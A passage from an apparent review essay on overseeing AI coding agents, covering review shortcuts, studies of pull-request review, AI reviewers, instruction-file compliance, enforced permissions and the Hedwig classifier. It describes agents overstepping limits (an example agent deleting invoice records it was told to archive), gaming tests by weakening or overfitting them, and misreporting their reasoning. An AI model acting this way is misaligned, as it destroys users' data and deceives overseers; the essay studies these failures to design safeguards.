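To save time, participants relied on four heuristics, which the researchers see as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The first is to treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did. One participant looked at the plan and the result but did not care what happened in between. This fails when an agent departs from its plan, as the invoice agent does when it deletes records it was supposed to archive.

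Participants also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code, and an AI could regenerate it whenever the requirements changed. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite several studies of patches that pass their tests and still do not work.

Another shortcut was to skim the names of changed functions, the agent's summary or a diagram it had drawn. A reviewer who skims can spot a missing component but can easily miss one wrong condition in a deletion command. The summary may also be wrong. One participant estimated that an agent was mistaken about its own reasons 10% of the time, while sounding very confident.

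Finally, participants trusted agents in areas they did not know well. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Reviewers who do this rely most on the agent where they are least able to spot its errors. Another participant gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but both agents may make the same mistake if the prompt leaves out an important fact.

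Using several of these shortcuts together gives less protection than it seems to, because the agent's plan, tests and summary can all look reassuring to the reviewer while depending on the same mistake. If the invoice agent wrongly decides that two equal amounts mean a duplicate, it will propose removing the second invoice, write tests that check that the invoice is gone, and report success in its summary.

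### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how well people understand their own program after an agent has written it. Fifty-four computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to the full files.

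| Question | Correct, agent group | Correct, chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would get half of the snippet questions right, so the agent group barely recognised its own code. But a reviewer can look code up, so understanding what it does matters more than remembering it. The agent group was much worse at explaining the purpose of a piece of code but about as good at predicting the effect of a change. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that these students understood how the page behaved without understanding the code.

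The students then had 20 minutes to add features, this time with only the chatbot to help. The agent group had done better on the original task, but now did about as well as the other group. According to the researchers' statistical model, the agent group's better starting code helped them about as much as their weaker understanding of it held them back. Only 16% of all participants had expected to extend their program.

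Reviewing more carefully may have helped. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically by sending another prompt. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the file-by-file reviewers already knew more about web programming. They still scored lower on average than the chatbot group.

Balepur and colleagues used a small task and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so their figures may not apply to professionals with newer agents. A professional reviewer has more practice reading other people's code but may know less about a particular change than these students, who had at least written the prompts.

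### When pull requests arrive faster than reviews

Suppose a team can review 10 pull requests a day and receives 5. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose output rose to 2.09 times its old level. The same increase would bring this team 10.45 pull requests a day, 0.45 more than it can review. Its backlog would keep growing, reaching 9 after 20 working days and 117 after 260, or about a year.

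Delays start well before the team reaches its limit, because pull requests arrive unevenly and some take longer to review. If the team reviews them one at a time, and both the gaps between arrivals and the review times vary randomly (with exponential distributions), the average time from arrival to the end of review, in working days, is

1 / (reviews possible per day − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average time until reviewed |
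|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10.45 | Keeps growing |

Repeat reviews count toward the number of reviews a team can do in a day. If the agent regenerates every pull request once and the reviewer rereads each one in full, 5 pull requests a day require 10 reviews. The team can review fewer pull requests in a day when they are larger.

The team can also keep up by spending less time on each review. Handling 10.45 a day requires only about 4% less time per review, but leaves no slack. To return to an average of 0.2 days, the team would need the capacity to review 15.45 a day, which means cutting the time per review by 35%.

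### What happened at one company

The company in the study sells customer support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests and records of AI use for 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

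In total, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times. With those figures, the imaginary team above would receive 15.5 a day and be able to review 15, so its backlog would still grow. The company avoided this mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
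| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while approving twice as many without comment, so most of the extra work seems to have received light review at best. However, an approval without a comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

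Pull requests that received written human comments took longer than they had before the surge. Before it, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again mainly because fewer pull requests went through review with written human comments.

AI use probably explains only part of the increase in output. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and output was rising across the company. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

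### What a flat revert rate shows

Although people reviewed less of the code, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same project, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same margin.

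This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If lighter review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would probably have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues claim no more than this, and they say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

The number of failures can rise even if the failure rate stays flat. If 2% of pull requests need to be undone, a company that merges 100 a day has two failures, and one that merges 310 a day has about six. In the study, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

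A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. If people read less code, they may notice fewer faults, so the revert rate could stay flat while quality declined. Some harm takes months to surface. The accounts department might not discover that corrected invoices are missing until an audit, and nobody would then revert the invoice agent's code, because that would not restore the records. The revert rate also doesn't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain.

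The merge rate is weaker evidence still. More lenient reviewers merge more pull requests, whatever the quality of the code.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular open-source projects. They found that 61% received no review and only 16% received one from a human.

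Those figures seem to show that people neglect agents' work, but the projects themselves explain much of the result. In projects where the researchers could compare pull requests from agents and people, both received human reviews about equally often. These percentages come from the paper's counts:

| | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any review | 71% | 65% |
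| Review by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |

The content of people's comments differed more. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix the formatting, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding those and automated commands, reviewed pull requests averaged about 0.6 human comments if an agent wrote them and 1.1 if a person did. These still include remarks such as "thanks", so the number of substantive comments was lower. But the data leave out anyone who read a pull request and merged it without posting a review.

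The evidence is mixed on whether AI-generated code goes through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong, Noei and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues at their company found no difference in rounds, although AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end.

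### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is an agent that reads a pull request and comments on it. If AI reviewers were good enough, a "lights-off" software factory could write and review code with almost no people involved. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how close they are to this, using 1,800 past pull requests that had introduced a bug, 1,000 from open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. People had found each of these bugs during review or after the merge. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug, and they succeeded if one of their top five comments identified it.

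On the open-source pull requests, the best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. The second figure better supports using AI reviewers, because those bugs had got past whatever human review took place.

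It still missed more than a quarter of the bugs. AI reviewers did worse on large or varied pull requests and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the program. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, where finding a bug more often depended on knowledge of the wider project. These are the cases where a human reviewer would most want help with an agent's code.

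The test did not count false alarms or have people review the same pull requests under the same conditions, so it cannot show whether AI reviewers are better than people. Many of the pull requests also predate coding agents, so the results may not hold when a model reviews code written by another model or by itself. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes trusted a misleading description or comment. This is a particular risk with agents' pull requests because the agent usually writes the description too. If the agent writes that the deleted invoices were duplicates, an AI reviewer may accept the claim.

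Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily improve human review either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

### Choosing what people read

A team that cannot read everything can concentrate on the riskiest changes. Yang and colleagues recommend putting more review effort into complex pull requests. Companies should decide in advance which pull requests may go without human review, and should keep track of the code that people no longer read, according to He and colleagues. Complexity is an imperfect guide to risk, since changing one line can make a command delete the wrong invoices. The team should also consider whether a change affects stored data, payments or access rights.

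Suppose two of the 10.45 pull requests arriving each day are high-risk. The team reads those closely, along with a random tenth of the rest, which makes fewer than three close reviews a day. The random sample can reveal mistakes in the risk ratings, but only slowly. After 20 working days, it contains about 17 pull requests. If 5% of the supposedly low-risk changes have a serious fault, there is about a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) that the sample includes none of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the team would need about 59 samples, which take three and a half months to collect, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the fault.

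### Tests and specifications in place of reading

Programmers have stopped reading a layer of code before. In the 1950s, FORTRAN compilers began translating programs into machine instructions, and checking every instruction by hand became less practical. Ferris and Bonilla describe how people came to rely on other evidence, such as proofs, standard test suites and checks on individual translations. They also note that the comparison is limited, because a compiler receives exact instructions, whereas a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means, acts on systems that change, and may be able to edit its own tests.

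The operator of the healthcare platform in their case study relied on other evidence too. Each change went through automated tests and then to a separate AI reviewer that had not seen the coding agent's conversation. She then tried the change out and decided whether to release it. She could also have new agents audit larger parts of the system, or ask models from several companies a difficult question. The reviewers and auditors came from the same model family as the coding agent, so they may have missed the same problems.

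Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four published sources of security guidance that she had not used to write them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). This shows that she had thought of most standard concerns, but it does not show that the checks worked. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. A faulty check can therefore do damage if it can act on its results. The study cannot show whether her arrangement let through more or fewer bugs than a careful reading by an engineer would have.

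A specification helps by stating the required behaviour in advance. For the invoice ticket, it might require that each customer gets one email per invoice even when the mail server is slow, and that every corrected invoice stays in the database. Someone in accounts could check both requirements, and a developer or an agent could turn them into tests. Reviewing the requirements and tests takes far less time than reading the whole pull request, but it does not show whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

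### When an agent gets around the tests

An agent whose goal is to make the tests pass may change the tests. Suppose a test requires exactly one email and finds two. The agent could fix the program, or it could change the test to accept "at least one". It could also leave the test alone and overfit the program to it, for example by making the program wait slightly longer than the simulated delay.

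Errors in the code can also weaken the tests that an agent writes after it. Ferris and Bonilla cite evidence that language models shown incorrect code write less accurate tests and find fewer bugs with them.

A team can write the important tests first, have a person approve them, and stop the agent from editing them, which prevents the change to "at least one". The team can also hide some tests so that the agent cannot tailor its code to them. A hidden test with a longer delay would probably expose the longer wait, but somebody has to think of writing that test.

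Another method, used by the operator in the case study, is to recreate the cause of a failure after it has been fixed and confirm that the test fails. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. In the invoice program, a developer could remove the new code that records the first email, simulate a slow server and run the test. If the test still passes, it does not detect the original bug. This is a good way to check a test for a known fault, but it cannot reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, such as the loss of the corrected invoices, so someone in accounts would still have to check the list of records before action 44.

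## Setting the agent's limits in advance

Someone in accounts can check the list of records before action 44 only if the agent stops and waits there. The developer can arrange this before the run by deciding what the agent may read, change and spend, what counts as finished, and when it must stop. Her main job is then to set these limits, and she may do little during the run. She can think about the deletion without dozens of other prompts distracting her, and she can reuse most of the rules for the next ticket. However, she has to foresee what could go wrong before she knows what the agent will find.

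### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is text that the harness adds to the model's input at the start of each session. If the developer writes "never delete invoice records" there, the model receives the rule as input text, just as it receives the ticket, and may fail to follow it. An enforced limit is a setting in ordinary software outside the model, such as the harness or the database server. If the agent's database account lacks delete permission, the server rejects every delete command the agent sends.

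Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls CLAUDE.md files "context rather than enforced configuration", whereas the harness enforces permission rules. According to the documentation, the harness first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow it, and applies the first match. A developer therefore cannot deny all database commands and then add a rule allowing the harmless ones, because the deny rule would match first.

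Some common limits, and what they fail to prevent:

| Limit | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Denied files or commands | The harness refuses actions that match a pattern | A script can do the same thing without matching the pattern |
| Restricted credentials | A server refuses whatever the agent's account has no permission to do | The agent can make bad changes that its account permits |
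| Spending cap | The harness ends the run after a set amount of money, time or tokens | A deletion costs almost nothing |
| Stopping rule | The harness ends the run after, say, three failed attempts | A harmful action can succeed at the first attempt |

Restricted credentials are the strongest of these protections for the invoice records. If the agent hides the deletion command in a script at action 40, a pattern check for deletion commands may miss it at action 44, but the database server will still refuse it.

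### How well agents follow instruction files

Developers put many rules in these files. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of projects' instruction sets contain at least one rule. The most common specific subjects are checking the work before declaring it done (49.7%) and writing tests (48.2%). The files have no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed the rules, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out, so a developer may not notice when it ignores one.

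Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured this in 268 real projects. They used a language model to extract 14,902 possible instructions and to write small programs that check whether a commit (a saved set of code changes) satisfies an instruction. They could test only 2,053 of the instructions this way. Many of the rest were too vague, and following others would leave no trace in the code. "Run the linter", for example, is clear, but the finished files do not show whether the agent ran it.

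On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. This split is partly due to small samples, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents followed 86.2% either always or never. A developer who sees an agent follow a few rules therefore learns little about whether it will follow the others.

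The exact percentages are uncertain because only 67 of the 94 checking programs the researchers inspected tested the instruction correctly. A common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a requirement, which would make an agent seem to break a rule it had followed. Other programs reported compliance when they found no evidence either way. The study did not compare these agents with agents working without the files, so some of the instructions they followed may describe what they would have done anyway. Because the study examined only code changes, it could not test a rule against deleting records from a live database.

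Some evidence suggests that agents are less reliable at holding back than at doing extra work. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents followed instructions that extended their work, but not instructions that required them to undo it. They also opened the project's policy file in only 3.5% of 347 runs. The harness loads an instruction file automatically, so the agent doesn't have to open it, but a rule that tells the agent to leave a task unfinished may still fail.

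In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a rules file and a filter outside the model. Dhuri concluded that the file acted as advice, while the filter blocked every forbidden request. The experiment was small, and because of a scripting error, most runs with the rules file also had the filter, so it could not show how far the file alone restrains an agent.

Instruction files are still useful. Voria and colleagues cite a study in which agents used tools far more often when an instruction file named those tools. A file can also state facts that permission settings cannot, such as "a corrected invoice may have the same amount as the original". The developer needs both, because that sentence might prevent the wrong diagnosis in the invoice run, while a restricted account only limits the damage.

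### Loop specifications

In mid-2026, some developers began to argue that people should stop prompting coding agents at every step and instead design a "loop" that prompts the agents for them. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) calls the document that describes the loop a loop specification. It states what starts the agent, what the agent should achieve and how, how to check each result, and when to stop. It also gives the agent a memory, usually a file of progress and decisions, because the model retains nothing between runs. Macedo considers a loop worthwhile only when the result of one round changes what the agent does in the next.

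For the invoice ticket, a specification might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer assigns the ticket |
| Goal | Each customer receives one email per invoice, even when the mail server is slow |
| Work in each round | Make one change to the program |
| Check | Run the protected tests, including one with a slow mail server |
| Stopping rule | Stop when all tests pass, when two rounds bring no progress, when something blocks the work, or when the budget runs out |
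| Memory | A file that records the diagnosis, the evidence for it and any rejected explanations |

Macedo recommends naming the ways a run can end, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and never counting an error or an exhausted budget as success. This would help at action 43, when the agent cannot write to the archive, because it could end the run as "blocked" instead of deleting the records.

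The specification is a text document, so much of it is guidance unless the harness enforces it. In one version of Macedo's method, a second model checks the run's transcript to determine whether the agent has met the stopping condition. This check is less reliable than a program that counts failed rounds.

To see how people design loops in practice, Macedo classified by hand all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue. For 70% of the loops, the main check was a fixed test or rule, and 74% named their endings. A person had to start 78% of them. 36% included human approval, mostly before actions that were destructive, affected live systems, involved money or reached outside parties. Only one loop relied on a person as its main check of the results. The designers seem to have used people mainly to approve dangerous steps, and let software or another model judge the results.

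The 36% figure needs some caution because it appears only in the paper's discussion, which attributes it to an earlier section that does not report it. Macedo also does not report how many of the loops without an approval step contain dangerous actions, so some may not need one. One person classified the entries, and a catalogue of published examples may not represent what developers use every day. Macedo did not run any of the loops and released a tool for writing specifications without evaluating it, so there is no evidence yet that developers who use this method get better results.

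### Hedwig: limits that change with experience

A developer may not know in advance how much freedom to give an agent. Shukla and colleagues designed Hedwig, a coding agent, to learn how much from her decisions while keeping some limits fixed. She writes rules in ordinary language, and Hedwig sorts them into hard constraints and guidance and shows her its interpretation before saving it. In the researchers' demonstration, "never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint that software outside the model enforces. A request to reuse existing code where possible becomes guidance, and Hedwig adds guidance to the model's input when it seems relevant.

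When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig checks the hard constraints first. If they do not settle the matter, a classifier scores the action from 0 to 1. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The classifier is a logistic regression, which calculates

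score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

where *z* is a sum of the features, each multiplied by a learned weight. There are three possible outcomes, with these thresholds in the demonstration:

| Score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The action goes ahead without comment |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The action goes ahead, and Hedwig flags it for the developer to inspect later |
| Below 0.20 | Hedwig stops and asks the developer |

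Hedwig adjusts the weights after each of the developer's decisions. If she approves five changes to a minor file, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about that file, and if she refuses three changes to an important file, it becomes more likely to ask. The model has no access to the scores or the weights, so it cannot use them to work out how to avoid a check.

For an irreversible action, the middle outcome is as bad as the top one, because the developer sees the flag only after the records are gone. Hedwig does not yet account for whether an action can be undone, so the invoice developer would need a hard constraint on the deletion, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

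### What Hedwig's test shows

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks that together involved 11 write operations. They trained it on 20 decisions from a simulated cautious developer, repeated three times, and did the same for a permissive one. For comparison, they ran Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file describing each developer's preferences, and without any file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations needed a check-in, choosing four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

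| System | Check-ins for the cautious developer | Required check-ins caught | Check-ins for the permissive developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 4, all unnecessary |
| Claude Code with a file | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code without a file | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The two check-ins that Claude Code missed were for changes to the inputs a function accepts. The file explicitly required it to ask before making these changes, so this is another small example of an agent failing to follow an instruction file.

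The test establishes very little about Hedwig's reliability. The researchers ran each condition once, and the results for Hedwig and Claude Code differed on only two operations. A system that caught only 70% of required check-ins would still catch all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). No real developer took part, and a different judge might have chosen other operations. Hedwig also started with a history of decisions, while Claude Code had only the written preferences.

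Learning may not have produced the result. Hedwig always checks in about certain changes to a program's public functions, even with a developer it has learned to consult less often, and the four required check-ins all concerned public functions. If the four check-ins for the permissive developer were for the same operations, these fixed rules would have triggered all four without training, and learning would have added only two unnecessary check-ins for the cautious developer. The researchers call the evaluation illustrative and plan a study with people.

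### Learning from careless approvals

A classifier trained on a developer's approvals can learn from her careless decisions as well as her considered ones. If she approves database commands without reading them, each approval still raises the score of similar actions in standard logistic regression. Once the score passes 0.20, Hedwig stops asking about them. She then has fewer chances to refuse one, so the mistake will probably persist.

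Hedwig also treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that a developer prefers fewer check-ins. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so many of them would probably meet this threshold, including those who approve without looking. A careful developer with a reliable agent can have the same approval rate as a careless developer who has avoided problems by luck.

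Hedwig has some protection against careless approvals. It records failed tests and how carefully the developer reviews changes, and it keeps checking security-sensitive files even when her approval rate is high. She can also withdraw her trust in one part of the program without resetting the rest. The researchers have not tested whether these measures are enough.

A designer could add other safeguards. The tool could give more weight to decisions the developer made after opening the details than to those she made in a second. It could occasionally ask about an action it would normally allow, so that she can correct what it has learned. It could also learn from later results, such as whether someone had to undo the change, though it would learn too late about harm that takes months to discover. For irreversible actions, the simplest protection is not to use learned permissions at all.

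### Autonomy levels for agents

Levels offer a shorter way to describe an agent's limits. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five by the role of the user:

1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences, but the agent does the work.
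4. An approver signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck.
5. An observer can read a log of what the agent does, and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

An agent's autonomy can be treated as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult her at every step, or let a weak one do a simple job unattended. However, people who approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, and the agent may not know which actions are consequential.

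Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, instead define levels by what the agent has authority to do:

| Level | Carry out tasks | Divide tasks into smaller ones | Start new tasks | Change how the team works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No |
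| AL2, delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| AL3, proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its assignment | No |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this scheme, an agent's level changes with the task, the context and how people and agents are working together. For example, Hasan and colleagues describe AI agents that only make suggestions while a team writes requirements (AL1), then produce their own rankings when the team prioritises those requirements (AL2). Theirs is a vision paper with one worked example, so nobody has yet tested whether using these levels helps teams oversee agents better.

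One scale rates what the agent does and the other rates the developer's role, so a level on one doesn't determine the level on the other. An agent that divides up the invoice ticket and starts its own subtasks is at AL3 whether the developer is a consultant who comments on each stage or an approver who hears from it only before the migration.

Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, neither of these scales can describe the invoice run with a single level. The developer is a consultant when she comments on the plan after action 20, and an approver at action 38. Someone in accounts who picks out the duplicate records and leaves the agent to archive them would be a collaborator. A single level could serve as a ceiling for the whole run, which is how Feng and colleagues propose to use levels in certificates for agents. But a ceiling low enough to protect against the deletion would slow down the 57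 harmless actions, and raising it to suit those actions would leave the deletion unprotected.

### A rule set for the invoice run

The developer can instead write rules for kinds of action, and name the software that enforces each one:

| Action | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The other 57 actions: reading, editing and testing | Go ahead without asking, using a private branch and copies of the database and logs | A sandbox with no route to the live database or the real mail server |
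| Migration (38) | Try it on the copy and show that it can be reversed, then submit the exact script for the developer's approval | A separate release program, which holds the live password and runs only approved scripts |
| Deletion (44) | Delete nothing. Submit a list of suspected duplicates for someone in accounts to approve, so that the release program can mark them as archived | Database accounts that have no permission to delete invoices |
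| Push (60) | Push only to the private branch, and request a review before the code joins the shared one | A shared branch that rejects the agent's pushes |
| Anything else that would affect a live system | Stop and report what is blocking the work | The sandbox and the release program |

People now make three decisions instead of answering about 40 prompts. The accounts department, which knows the records best, makes one of those decisions. During the 57 routine actions, the agent can still ask a question when a wrong guess would waste more time than the interruption.

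An account that cannot delete records can still destroy information by overwriting every amount with zero, so the release program should change only the "archived" mark, and only for records on the approved list. The developer also has to keep the rules and tests where the agent cannot edit them. Even with these limits, a changed diagnosis is hard to detect, so the instruction file should tell the agent to report one, although the agent may fail to do so.

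The last row is for actions the developer did not foresee. Suppose the agent tries to test its repair by emailing real invoices to a few customers. The emails can't be recalled once sent, and she never thought to forbid sending them. A list of forbidden actions would allow this, but this rule set blocks it because the sandbox has no connection to the real mail server.

Setting up the copies, accounts and release program could easily take longer than fixing one ticket by hand. It is worthwhile for a team that gives agents many such tickets, since most of the setup can be reused. If the limits block too much ordinary work, though, developers will be tempted to loosen them, as some do when a sandbox interferes with their tests.
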